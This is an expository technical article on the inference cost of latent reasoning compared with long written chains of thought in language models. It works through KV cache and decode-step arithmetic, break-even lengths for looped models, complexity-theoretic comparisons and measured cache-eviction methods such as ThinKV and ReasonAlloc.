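# The inference cost of latent reasoning compared with long written chains of thought

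## How language models are served, and how they can reason without writing

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a language model carries out in its internal vectors, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers, without writing the steps as text. Most reasoning models instead generate a written chain (also called a chain of thought) before they answer. This chain often runs to thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference cost is the computation, time and memory that either method uses each time someone asks a question, and it excludes the one-off cost of training the model. The comparison matters for more than expense, because people can read a written chain but not the vectors.

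Researchers who work on latent methods usually begin with the computation that written reasoning requires. In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) list three objections to written chains: longer chains take more computation, much of it goes to prose that adds little to the reasoning, and each chain commits to its early tokens, so trying another path means generating more text. In an earlier paper from Meta, *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) object that a model spends nearly the same computation on every token, although most tokens in a chain only keep the text fluent and a few require hard planning. These are reasonable objections to waste, but how much money or time a provider saves by removing it depends on how servers run these models.

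### One request, from prompt to answer

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers whose weights are billions of numbers learned in training. A server handles each request in two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass and produces the first output token. During decode, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, each with a full pass through the layers, because each new token is part of the input to the next pass. Processing a 500-token prompt therefore takes one pass, while generating 500 tokens of output takes about 500. A written chain of thought is output, so the model produces nearly all of it during decode, the slower phase.

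Within each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the computation for one token draw on the tokens before it. Attention uses two vectors per token, a key and a value, which the server stores in the KV cache so it doesn't have to compute them again. Each request has its own cache, which gains one entry per token and which the server rereads in full at every decode step (Ho, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*). *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) reports a cache size of about 500 kilobytes per token for Llama-3.1-405B, a big open model from Meta, so a written chain of 10,000 tokens adds roughly 5 gigabytes. A server can also keep the cache between the turns of a conversation, so that the next turn needs prefill only for the new tokens (*Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV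 Storage*, 2026).

Each decode step moves the active weights and the KV cache from the accelerator's memory to its arithmetic units. Active weights are the ones used for a given token; many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. With a short context, the active weights are much larger than the cache. Ho and colleagues calculate that a server running Qwen-3.5-397B-A17B, which has 17 billion active weights, must load 15 gigabytes of cache per request at every step when the context reaches a million tokens, about as much data as the active weights.

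An accelerator moves data and does arithmetic at the same time, and whichever takes longer sets the duration of the step. If the arithmetic is the slower of the two, the operation is compute-bound; if the arithmetic units have to wait for data, it is memory-bound. One can tell which by comparing two ratios, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) defines as follows:

$$I = \frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{bytes accessed}}, \qquad I_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\text{peak operations per second}}{\text{memory bandwidth in bytes per second}}$$

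If $I$ is below $I_{\text{crit}}$, the operation is memory-bound. Decode for a single request is far below it, because each two-byte weight is used for one multiplication and one addition per token, or about one operation per byte. An accelerator that can do 1,000 trillion operations and read 4 trillion bytes per second has an $I_{\text{crit}}$ of 250, so decoding a single request uses less than half a percent of its arithmetic capacity. Prefill for a 1,000-token prompt uses each weight 1,000 times per load, which puts it well above $I_{\text{crit}}$ and makes it compute-bound on the same hardware.

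Servers use the idle arithmetic units by batching, which means decoding many requests in the same pass. One load of the weights then serves all of them, and above some batch size the multiplications with the weights become compute-bound. Each request has its own attention cache, which other requests can't use, so cache reads stay memory-bound at any batch size. For current models with full attention, Ho and colleagues estimate that these reads take over 94% of a decode step in large batches with a million tokens of context. Few written chains come near that length, but batching has the same effect at shorter lengths, where it reduces each request's share of the weight reads without reducing its cache reads.

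Requests in a batch finish at different times, since one user's answer may be 50 tokens long and another's chain of thought 20,000. With continuous batching, the server removes completed requests and adds waiting ones after every token. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) point out in *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* that this assumes every request in the batch goes through the same operations in a given pass. Ordinary text generation satisfies this assumption, but some latent methods do not.

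### Four things that "efficient" can mean

A claim that one way of reasoning is more efficient than another may refer to any of four quantities.

Arithmetic per answer is the number of operations the model performs from prompt to final token. It is easy to calculate and does not depend on the server, so papers about new architectures often report it.

Latency, the time one user waits, depends mostly on how many steps must happen in sequence and how long each takes. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the example of a provider serving Llama 3 70B at 70 tokens a second. At that speed, a written chain of 10,000 tokens delays the answer by about 143 seconds. More hardware can shorten each step, up to a point, but each step still cannot begin until the previous one ends.

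The memory each request uses is mainly its KV cache, which limits how many requests fit on an accelerator at once. If 100 gigabytes remain free after the weights are loaded, 20 requests with 5 gigabytes of cache each will fit. If each cache were half that size, 40 requests would fit.

Throughput is the number of tokens or requests that a server completes per second across all users. Throughput per accelerator largely determines the price of each token, because an accelerator costs about the same per hour whether it is busy or idle. If an accelerator costs $3.60 an hour and generates 1,000 tokens a second in total, a million tokens cost the provider $1. A method that doubles the throughput cuts this to 50 cents, though individual users may notice no difference in speed.

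A larger batch raises throughput but makes each user's tokens arrive more slowly. *Inference economics of language models* treats this as the central trade-off in the business of serving models and computes, for several popular models, the fastest generation a provider can offer at a given cost per token.

The same kind of conflict appears in latent reasoning. In *Parallel Continuous Chain-of-Thought with Jacobi Iteration*, Wu, Teng and Tu (2025) compared two latent methods on GPT-2 Small, a very small language model. One generated 12 internal vectors in sequence, while the other updated 24 vectors together in four passes. The second method needs more arithmetic and memory, since it performs 96 vector updates instead of 12 and leaves twice as many latent entries in the cache. But it processed a batch of 100 questions on one A6000 graphics card in 0.199 seconds, compared with 0.443 for the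 sequential method, because it needs only four passes that must run one after another instead of 13 (both counts include the pass over the question). This result may not carry over to a large model on a busy server, because once the arithmetic units are full, performing eight times as many updates takes time that could have gone to other users' requests.

Conversely, a method can cut the arithmetic and save almost no time. Schwethelm and colleagues show that removing some tokens from a small batch barely shortens the step, because the server still has to load all the weights.

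### Three ways to reason without writing

Ouali and colleagues sort latent methods by direction. Some generate internal vectors one after another, some refine a whole block of vectors together, and some work vertically, within the model's hidden states or by looping its layers. The serving cost of each method depends mainly on what one step involves and what happens to the written chain.

Generating latent thoughts one after another goes back to Coconut, which Hao and colleagues published in December 2024. In ordinary decoding, the model converts the last layer's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the server picks one token, and the model looks up that token's vector as the next input. Coconut skips these steps and uses the last layer's vector directly as the next input. Hao and colleagues call this vector a continuous thought. One special token marks the start of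 the latent phase and another marks its end, after which the model generates text as usual.

A continuous thought therefore takes about as much work as a written token. Each requires one full pass and adds one entry to the cache, and the next pass cannot start until the current one finishes. Hao and colleagues describe inference as "analogous to standard language model decoding". So the method can save work only by needing fewer steps, which training is meant to achieve. At stage $k$ of training, the researchers replace the first $k$ written reasoning steps of each example with $k \times c$ continuous thoughts, where $c$ is a number they choose. The method also needs a way to decide when to stop. Hao and colleagues tried both a small classifier that makes this decision and a constant number of thoughts. They found that both worked comparably well and mostly used the constant number because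 it was simpler.

Continuous thoughts can shorten the written chain or remove it entirely. Hao and colleagues tested this on logic puzzles that take up to six steps, forcing the same trained model to use from zero to six continuous thoughts. When the model used only a few, it wrote out the remaining steps in words, but with more it might output only the answer.

In one form of latent reasoning, the server adds a small, fixed number of latent tokens to the prompt, and the model processes them in parallel. The simplest version needs only one pass. *Rethinking Latent Reasoning for Generative Recommendation* (2026), which studies systems that recommend items to users, appends the same $N$ thought tokens to every user's history, runs one ordinary prefill over the whole sequence, and then decodes the recommended item. The tokens' internal vectors still differ from user to user, because attention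 lets them draw on the history before them. This method adds $N$ positions to prefill and to the cache, but the reasoning requires no decode steps.

In a single pass, a thought token at each layer can draw only on what the layer below computed for the tokens before it, so one thought cannot start from the finished result of the previous one, as it would in a sequence of continuous thoughts. Wu and colleagues' method is nearly the same as adding blank "pause" tokens to the prompt when it makes one pass over the block, but with enough passes it performs the same computation as a sequence of continuous thoughts. GPT-2 Small solved 49% of a set of school mathematics problems with four passes and 39% with pause tokens, while in the larger Llama 3.2 1B the gap was under two percentage points. Ouali and colleagues use even more passes. By default, their method turns a block of eight vectors from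 random noise into a usable thought over 20 rounds of refinement.

In all these versions, the model goes directly from the block to the answer without writing a chain of thought. The developer fixes the size of the block beforehand, so the amount of computation the reasoning needs is also known beforehand. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a related limit in another recommendation system, where the number of latent tokens has a fixed maximum regardless of the length of the written reasoning they replace.

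A **looped model** runs the same block of layers several times for each token. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained one with 3.5 billion parameters. Two initial layers turn the input into internal vectors, a shared block of four layers processes them, and two final layers predict the next token. The shared block runs $R$ times, where $R$ is the loop count, and each run takes in the outputs of the previous run and the initial layers. A token therefore passes through $2 + 4R + 2$ layers, which is 132 when $R = 32$, although the model stores only eight.

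All this looping happens inside a single decode step, before the model emits a token. It adds computation to every token the model handles, whether in the prompt, a written chain or the answer, without replacing any of them. In a September 2026 newsletter article, Sebastian Raschka explains that Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice, needs the weight memory of a 22-layer model but the computation and KV cache of a 44-layer one. More loops also mean a longer wait for each token, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes. Some looped models therefore allow early exit, which stops the loop for easy tokens before the maximum loop count.

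A looped model can still write as long a chain of thought as any other model, and the server then runs every loop for each token in the chain. Geiping and colleagues present looping as an alternative to generating more tokens, and a developer can train a looped model to answer immediately, but the architecture doesn't require this. They also say that looping is "not at odds" with longer written reasoning, and Raschka makes the same point in a note about press reports that had conflated the two.

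Looping might shorten the chain if more computation per token lets the model reach the answer in fewer tokens. Raschka considers this plausible and adds that a larger conventional model would have the same effect. He also cites a related experiment from August 2026, in which researchers fed each token's final vector into the next step alongside the written token. Their one-billion-parameter model wrote shorter chains on a mathematics test without losing accuracy, but the chains were no longer shorter after they trained the model to follow instructions.

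## What the arithmetic says about the cost of each method

A model's size and a few figures from an accelerator's specification sheet are enough to estimate how long a decode step takes. *Inference economics of language models* and *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, both derive such formulas. A simple version counts the bytes the accelerator must read in a step and the operations it must perform.

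### The time one step takes

At two operations per parameter and token, a step for a batch of $b$ requests takes about $2Nb$ operations in a model with $N$ parameters. During the same step, the accelerator reads all the weights once, which is $W$ bytes, and reads each request's KV cache, which holds $s$ tokens of $c$ bytes each on average. If the reads and the arithmetic overlap perfectly, the slower of the two sets the time:

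$$t_{\text{step}} = \max\left(\frac{W + b\,s\,c}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

$B$ is the memory bandwidth and $C$ is the peak arithmetic speed. How To Scale Your Model uses a slightly stricter version, which adds the time for cache reads to the larger of the weight-reading time and the arithmetic time. The two versions give the same result whenever reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, as it does in all the decode calculations below.

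Take a model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits (2 bytes), so that its weights fill 16 GB. It has 32 layers, and each layer stores eight pairs of keys and values per token, each key and value being 128 numbers long. These are the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 8B. The cache then needs

$$c = 2 \times 2\text{ bytes} \times 128 \times 8 \times 32 = 131{,}072\text{ bytes} = 128\text{ KiB per token},$$

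where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A written chain of 8,000 tokens adds 1.05 GB.

The model runs on one H100, a widely used accelerator. For the version it sells for large servers, NVIDIA lists 80 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second and 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet, the last figure assumes sparsity, a feature that skips zeros in specially prepared weights. An ordinary model doesn't use this feature, so its peak is half as high, at about 989 trillion operations per second.

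### An 8,000-token written chain

With one user, reading the weights takes 16 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s, or 4.8 milliseconds per step, so 8,000 steps take about 38 seconds. The cache reads add 1.25 seconds over the whole chain. The arithmetic alone would take 0.13 seconds at peak speed, so the arithmetic units do useful work about 0.3% of the time.

With 64 users whose chains are at different stages, the average request has 4,000 tokens in its cache. The server reads about 34 GB of cache per step, twice as much as it reads in weights.

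| | 1 request | 64 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Weights read per step | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Cache read per step (average) | 0.5 GB | 34 GB |
| Time for all reads | 4.9 ms | 14.8 ms |
| Time for the arithmetic | 0.02 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Each user's wait for the chain | 39 s | 118 s |
| Accelerator time per chain | 39 s | 1.8 s |

Each user in the batch waits three times as long, but the accelerator time per chain falls by a factor of 21. At the rental rate of $2 an hour that *Inference economics of language models* assumes, the chain costs about 2.2 cents when run alone and 0.1 cents in the batch.

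Even larger batches would save much less, because each chain needs its own 1.25 seconds of cache reads no matter how many requests share the weight reads. The card's memory would also fill up. After the weights, it has room for 61 complete chains, so a batch of 64 fits only because most of its chains are unfinished.

With short contexts, decode on this card becomes compute-bound at $b = 2C/2B$, or about 295 requests. Once the average context passes about 410 tokens, decode stays memory-bound however many requests are added, because reading each request's cache takes longer than doing its arithmetic. The number of operations therefore hardly affects the cost of serving a long written chain on this hardware, so a paper's count of the operations a latent method saves is a poor guide to how much it reduces that cost. The cost depends on the bytes read, and latency depends on both the bytes read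 and the number of steps.

A provider can also shorten the wait by splitting the model across several accelerators, each of which reads only its part of the weights. The accelerators must exchange results several times in every layer, and these exchanges take longer as the group grows. *Inference economics of language models* gives a formula for the best group size. For this model, assuming one microsecond per hop between accelerators as the paper does, the best size is about 11 accelerators, with a minimum of about 1 millisecond per token. The 8,000-token chain would still take about 8 seconds and would use more than twice as much accelerator time as on a single card. The wait can fall further only if the model takes fewer sequential steps or produces more than one token per step.

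In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. *Inference economics of language models* reports that this can as much as double generation speed at the same cost. The simple formula omits this speedup, the arithmetic inside attention (about an eighth more at 4,000 tokens of context), scheduling, and the hours when a server has too few customers to fill a batch.

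Real systems also run slower than the formula predicts. *Inference Arithmetic*, an online technical talk, reports 20 to 50% of theoretical peak throughput in benchmarks of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Schwethelm and colleagues found that the gap varies with the shape of the model. They timed one pass through the shared layers of two looped models on an H100 and estimated how much of that time doesn't depend on batch size, which they attribute to loading weights. For Ouro 1.4B, which has 1.2 billion shared parameters in 24 narrow layers, this was about 5.4 milliseconds, although reading that many weights should take 0.7. For Geiping and colleagues' model, Huginn, which has 1.6 billion shared parameters in four wide layers, it was 2.3 milliseconds, against an ideal of 1.0. The formula is therefore better for comparing two ways of using one model than for predicting how long either will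 take.

### Six continuous thoughts instead of a chain

Suppose the same model replaces its 8,000 written tokens with six continuous thoughts, the largest number in Hao and colleagues' logic-puzzle test. Experiments would have to show whether six vectors can do the same reasoning as a chain that long. The arithmetic only shows what the provider would save if they could.

A continuous thought takes as long to generate as a written token, so six of them take 29 milliseconds on an otherwise idle card. The user also has to wait for the model to process the prompt and write the answer. In the ShareGPT conversations that Schwethelm and colleagues used as a workload, prompts average 267 tokens and answers 311. At those lengths, the prompt takes about 5 milliseconds and the answer 1.5 seconds.

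The total request time thus falls from about 41 seconds to 1.5. The number of reasoning steps drops by a factor of 1,333, but the wait drops by a factor of only 27, because generating the answer now takes 98% of the time. Halving the remaining steps would save another 14 milliseconds.

In a batch of 64, the saving in accelerator time is larger, from about 2.1 seconds per request to 0.034, or a factor of about 60. Batching had already cut the time each request spends on weight reads, so most of the remaining time went to rereading the chain's cache. Removing the chain also cuts the accelerator time for each answer token to less than a quarter of what it was, because the model rereads a few hundred cached tokens after six thoughts, compared with over 8,000 after a written chain.

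Batching also increases the prompt's share of the remaining accelerator time, because prefill already keeps the arithmetic units busy and gains little from more requests. Prefill takes about 14% of the accelerator time in the example with six thoughts. It would take nearly half with the long articles in another of Schwethelm and colleagues' workloads (6,989 tokens of prompt and 370 of answer on average). A provider whose customers send long documents therefore gains less from shortening the reasoning further.

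The saving also depends on the length of the written chain. If the model could have solved the problem with a 200-token chain, the request would have taken about 2.5 seconds on the idle card, and using six continuous thoughts instead would save 38% of that time, rather than 96%. Shortening the original example's 8,000-token chain to 200 tokens would therefore have achieved nearly all of the saving.

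### How much shorter a looped model's chain must be

A looped model saves time only if its chain is shortened enough to offset the time the loops add to each token. In the plain version of the architecture, as *LoopKV* (2026) describes, each loop writes its own keys and values and attends to those that the same loop wrote for earlier tokens. *Parallel Loop Transformer for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling* (2025), from ByteDance, calculates that, for a fixed number of weights, running the model through $R$ loops therefore multiplies the arithmetic, the cache and the decode latency per token by $R$.

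Looping all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model four times raises the computation per token from 16 billion operations to 64 billion, the time from 4.8 milliseconds to 19, and the cache from 128 KiB to 512 KiB. If the model writes the same 8,000 tokens, one user waits about 158 seconds instead of 39.

If the unlooped model writes $n$ tokens, how few must the looped one write to cost the same? Call that number $m$. For arithmetic, the condition is $R \cdot 2N \cdot m = 2N \cdot n$, which gives $m = n/R$. Weight reads and the final size of the cache are also proportional to the loop count times the number of tokens, so they give the same answer. Cache reads behave differently, because a shorter chain means both fewer steps and less to read at each step. Over a chain of $n$ tokens, the server reads $1 + 2 + \dots + n \approx n^2/2$ cache entries, so

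$$R\,c\,\frac{m^2}{2} = c\,\frac{n^2}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{n}{\sqrt{R}}.$$

| Cost | Unlooped, 8,000 tokens | Break-even length | With four loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 128 trillion operations | $n/R$ | 2,000 tokens |
| Weight reads (one user) | 128 TB | $n/R$ | 2,000 tokens |
| Final cache size | 1.05 GB | $n/R$ | 2,000 tokens |
| Total cache reads | 4.2 TB | $n/\sqrt{R}$ | 4,000 tokens |

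The break-even length for time lies between the two results, depending on how much of the step the server spends on cache reads. It is about 2,050 tokens for one user and about 3,300 for the batch of 64, so the looped chain can be longer on a busy server and still break even. At that length, the batch would hold about 56 GB of cache instead of 34 GB, which nearly fills the card. A long prompt moves the break-even back towards $n/R$, because the model rereads the prompt's cache in every loop of every step. With an 8,000-token prompt, total cache reads break even at about 2,600 tokens instead of 4,000.

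When a model loops only some of its layers, the ratio of layers run to layers stored replaces $R$. For Geiping and colleagues' model at 32 loops, that ratio is 132 to 8, so each token takes 16.5 times as much compute as one pass through the stored layers.

A model that loops and writes no chain doesn't necessarily use less compute either, because it runs the loops for every token of the answer. With 32 loops over all its layers, the 8-billion-parameter model would need 9,952 passes to write a 311-token answer. The unlooped model needs 8,311 to write both the 8,000-token chain and the answer. Looping in place of writing works best when the answer is short, unless early exit lets most of the answer's tokens use fewer loops.

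*LoopCoder-v2* gives some reason to doubt that developers would drop the written chain. In a trained model with two loops, looping alone produced only single-digit gains on reasoning benchmarks. Combining looping with a written chain produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. A developer who follows that result keeps the chain and uses additional compute for the loops.

### Why shared weights still have to be read again

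With weight sharing, every loop uses the same 16 GB of weights, but the accelerator must still fetch them from main memory each time. Its arithmetic units can only work from a much smaller store on the chip, which *Inference economics of language models* puts at 50 megabytes per accelerator. One layer of the 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 500 megabytes, so by the time the accelerator has run layer 32, it has overwritten layer 1 and must fetch it again for the next loop. Holding the whole block on the chips would take about 320 accelerators.

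Weight sharing does save memory capacity. A conventional model with 128 different layers of the same size would store about 64 GB of weights and read the same 64 GB per token as the looped model. On an 80 GB card, it would leave 16 GB for caches, while the looped model leaves 64 GB and can serve about four times as many requests at once, which raises throughput.

*Parallel Loop Transformer* similarly reports that looping helps when models must have the same number of parameters, but not when they must have the same latency, which it describes as the more typical constraint in practice. Later designs try to run loops in parallel or share one cache among them, which changes the factors of $R$ above.

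### Problems that latent reasoning can solve in fewer steps

The minimum number of steps latent reasoning needs is partly a mathematical question. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) represents a problem as a graph of small calculations, some of which need the results of others. The graph's size is the total number of calculations, and its depth is the number in the longest sequence where each calculation needs the result of the one before. For example, adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions but has a depth of only 10, because the additions in each round (512 in the first) can all happen at once.

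They prove that a written chain can solve such a problem by writing down one result at a time, in a number of steps proportional to the size of the graph. Continuous thoughts and looped models can solve it in a number of steps proportional to the graph's depth, because a wide enough vector can hold many results and the model can compute them together.

This shows what each method can do, but not that a written chain couldn't do better. For that, Xu and Sato turn to a standard measure of parallel computation. For inputs of length $n$, the class $\mathsf{TC}^k$ contains the problems that a logic circuit of reasonable (polynomial) size can solve with a depth of about $\log^k n$. Given about $\log^k n$ steps each, they show that

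$$\mathsf{Latent}[\log^k n] = \mathsf{TC}^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathsf{Written}[\log^k n] \subseteq \mathsf{TC}^{k-1}.$$

So latent reasoning can solve more problems in that many steps if $\mathsf{TC}^k$ is larger than $\mathsf{TC}^{k-1}$, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

Xu and Sato also trained models on four problems with a lot of parallel structure. In one, the models multiplied 64 elements of a mathematical group in order. The looped model got every answer right with six loops, while the written chain needed 32 steps. With four loops or 16 steps, both scored under 1%. On evaluating arithmetic expressions, the looped model scored 99.4% with four loops, and the written chain scored 82.5% with 64 steps. The looped model's advantage was less clear for edit distance, the number of changes that turn one string into another, where it scored 90.7% with eight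 loops and the written chain scored 94.8% with 64 steps.

A loop in these experiments takes more arithmetic than a written step, because Xu and Sato's looped model recomputes every position in the input on each loop, while a written step processes one new token and reads the rest from the cache. In the group problem, six loops over 64 positions take 384 token computations, while processing the prompt once and writing 32 steps takes 96 in total. At equal model size, the looped model therefore does four times the arithmetic. They acknowledge that comparing step counts may look unfair for this reason, but argue that it's reasonable for latency because the extra arithmetic uses processing units that would otherwise be idle.

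The cost model supports treating one loop as equivalent to one written token only for short inputs and a single user. On the example's H100, a loop over a 267-token prompt takes as long as one written token because the time for both is set by loading the same weights. With an 8,000-token input, a loop takes as long as 27 written tokens. On a busy server, even a loop over 267 tokens uses about 20 times as much accelerator time as one written token in the batch of 64.

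The theorem also allows two things that a count of steps leaves out. The internal vectors can grow wider as the input gets longer, which amounts to adding processors, and each input length can have a different model. A provider normally serves one model of fixed size. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) addresses part of this by constructing looped models that can replace written steps with loops and whose learned size doesn't depend on the input length. The result applies to the particular computations the construction simulates, and the paper does not claim that a model can do without all its intermediate tokens.

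### Where a written chain keeps an advantage

A model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, and Xu and Sato prove that this randomness can help. Some counting problems, such as counting the ways to make a certain kind of logical formula true, are very hard to solve exactly, but a program can estimate the answer well by taking random samples. A written chain can carry out such a method because each token can be a random choice. Latent reasoning as Xu and Sato define it can't, because it is deterministic between output tokens. The result depends on the unproven assumption that randomness makes some of these approximations easier.

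In their experiment on coloring graphs at random, the written chain sampled the valid colorings more evenly, while the looped model repeatedly produced colorings from a smaller set. The written chain's advantage comes from its random choices and doesn't require the text to be readable. The proof doesn't cover latent methods that add randomness to their vectors, such as Ouali and colleagues' method of refining random noise.

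The cache entries that make a long written chain expensive to serve can also act as extra memory for later steps. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) compares written chains with looped models that carry only limited information from one loop to the next, and finds that these models run short of memory before they run short of parallel depth. Compressing a looped model's state to reduce its cache could therefore remove some of the ability that the loops were meant to provide.

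None of these theorems shows that training will find the solutions they prove exist. Xu and Sato found looped models easier to train than Coconut and used only looped models to represent latent reasoning in their experiments, so their results don't test continuous thoughts. They chose problems with known algorithms and trained the models that write chains on the steps of those algorithms. A chain that a commercial model writes about a legal question or a software bug has no known graph, and nobody can say in advance how many of its 8,000 tokens had to come one after another. Xu and Sato leave realistic tasks to future work.

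## Measurements of long written chains on servers, and how far they can be made cheaper

A provider would compare a latent method with the written chain as its servers already run it, after applying every optimization that works on text. Larger savings from those optimizations leave less for latent reasoning to save.

### How reasoning models behave on a server

*Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared four pairs of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each pair had an ordinary model and a version that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains. The models ran in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving engines, and answered questions from GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH-500 (harder mathematics), AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition) and GPQA (difficult science questions).

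In the first tests, each batch of requests started only after every request in the previous batch had finished. The ordinary models typically used less than 3% of the memory reserved for the KV cache. The reasoning models' use swung between 3% and 70% in extreme cases, because the cache grows as each chain gets longer and the engine discards it when the request ends. Their completion times also varied much more. Easy questions finished early while a few hard ones kept running, and throughput fell until they reached an answer or the token limit.

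Continuous batching would have filled the empty places, so Li and colleagues also sent requests in random bursts, which is closer to real traffic. Memory then became the problem. With the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the cache stayed close to full for long periods, and some new requests had to queue. The researchers attribute this to stragglers accumulating on the server. A long chain therefore also delays people whose requests haven't started yet, an effect the step-time formula leaves out.

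One simple remedy is to cap the length of the chain. Li and colleagues tried limits of up to 20,000 tokens and found that 4,096 to 8,192 were enough for good accuracy on most datasets. On AIME and GPQA, accuracy declined as the limit rose, which they suggest may be a sign of overthinking.

They also tested four standard optimizations: speculative decoding, weight quantization, cache quantization, and prefix caching. Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits, and prefix caching reuses cache entries when prompts begin with the same text.

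| Optimization | Effect on speed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in 8 bits (FP8) or 4 bits (GPTQ) | Same or faster | About 3% lost at most on most datasets, but GPTQ lost 15–25% on the hardest mathematics |
| Weights in 4 bits (AWQ or Linear 4-bit) | Nearly twice as slow | Little change |
| Cache in 8 bits | Faster | Little change at 14 and 32 billion parameters, near-total collapse at 7 billion |
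| Prefix caching | Faster from 14 billion parameters, slower for some models under 8 billion | Little change |
| Speculative decoding | Shorter running time, lower throughput | Little change |

Two of the 4-bit methods slowed decoding, although using fewer bytes should speed it up. Li and colleagues suspect that the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed with a quantized cache mainly because the model and the engine were incompatible. A provider's savings therefore depend partly on software that was still immature when they ran these tests.

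### Keeping only part of the cache

Cache eviction reduces the memory that a long chain occupies. At regular intervals, the server scores each token in the cache, usually by the attention weight it has received from recent tokens. It keeps the highest-scoring tokens up to a fixed budget and deletes the keys and values of the others. The deleted tokens stay in the written text, but later steps can no longer attend to them. With a budget of $k$ tokens, a chain of $n$ tokens needs about $nk$ cache reads instead of $n^2/2$, which is 16 times fewer for a chain of 32,768 tokens and a budget of 1,024.

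*ThinKV* (Ramachandran, Neseem and colleagues, 2025) combines eviction with quantization. It sorts the chain into passages of reasoning, execution (calculating or writing code) and transition (expressing doubt or backtracking). The three kinds differ in how many earlier tokens receive almost no attention, so the server can classify a passage without analysing its words. It measures this in four layers every 128 tokens and compares the result with thresholds from 100 sample prompts.

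The server then stores reasoning and execution passages in 4 bits per number and transitions in 2 bits, instead of the usual 16. Whenever the model makes a new transition, the server halves the stored length of every earlier passage, starting from 128 tokens and stopping at 4. The researchers chose this rule because they found that earlier passages have less influence once the model changes direction. When they let passages shrink to nothing, the model lost track of its reasoning and repeated itself.

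On AIME, models with 8 and 14 billion parameters lost less than 4% of their accuracy with about 1.3% of the cache. Results with a budget of 1,024 tokens were more mixed. Ramachandran and colleagues report a loss of 1% or less for most models and datasets, but some losses are larger in their own comparison with other quantization methods. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, fell from 73.3% to 70.3% on AIME and from 55.5% to 50.5% on a coding benchmark.

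Quantization alone saved much less than its bit count suggests, because the quantized models produced longer chains. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the chains became up to 5.1 times as long. Eviction did not lengthen chains to a similar degree, and combining it with quantization limited the growth.

The next table compares ThinKV's speed with that of two other methods. R1-Llama-8B is one of DeepSeek's reasoning models and has the same dimensions as the 8-billion-parameter example. The ReasonAlloc rows show accuracy on AIME, and the ReasonCache rows show an average over seven benchmarks.

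| Method and cache budget | Model, accelerator and chain length | Requests at once | Tokens per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | R1-Llama-8B, A100, 32,000 tokens | 13 | 297.5 | 50% |
| ThinKV, 2,048 tokens | Same | 290 | 4,688 | 50% |
| Full cache | R1-Llama-8B, RTX 4090, 16,000 tokens | 2 | 39.66 | 50.4% |
| ReasonAlloc, 2,048 tokens | Same | 8 | 159.70 | 50.4% |
| ReasonAlloc, 1,024 tokens | Same | 8 | 218.82 | 49.2% |
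| Full cache | R1-Qwen-32B, A800, length varies | Varies | 162.8 | 68.6% |
| ReasonCache, about 22% of cache saved | Same | Varies | 254.5 | 66.5% |

ThinKV raises throughput mainly by fitting more requests on the GPU at once. With one request at a time, it was only marginally faster than the full cache. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, it served 711 requests at once and generated 8,412 tokens a second, 28 times as many as the full cache. But each user received about 12 tokens a second, compared with 23 with the full cache, so a 32,000-token chain would take about 45 minutes instead of 23 minutes. A provider can also use part of the memory saving to speed up responses. In a separate test with eight users for both methods, ThinKV cut the wait by up to 58%.

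*ReasonAlloc* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) divides the budget among a model's layers and attention heads. Each layer has several heads, which pick out different information from the earlier text. Covering most of a head's attention takes nearly 500 tokens for some heads and fewer than 50 for others in the same layer. The method sets each layer's share in advance from a few sample prompts and redistributes it among the heads every 128 tokens.

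The increase from 39.66 to 218.82 tokens per second comes from eviction in general, since R-KV, an older method that gives every layer and head the same budget, ran at 218.85. Dividing the budget unevenly, as ReasonAlloc does, improves accuracy instead, from 45.4% with R-KV to 49.2% on AIME. In one competition problem, the R-KV run lost an equation it had derived earlier and guessed 7, while the ReasonAlloc run kept the equation and reached the correct answer, 601.

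A budget that works for one model can be too small for another. At 1,024 tokens, the larger R1-Qwen-14B fell from 65.8% to 44.2% on AIME, and it needed about 3,000 tokens to recover. Liu and colleagues measured speed on a consumer graphics card with Hugging Face Transformers, a general-purpose library, so the factor of 5.5 may not hold on an optimized server.

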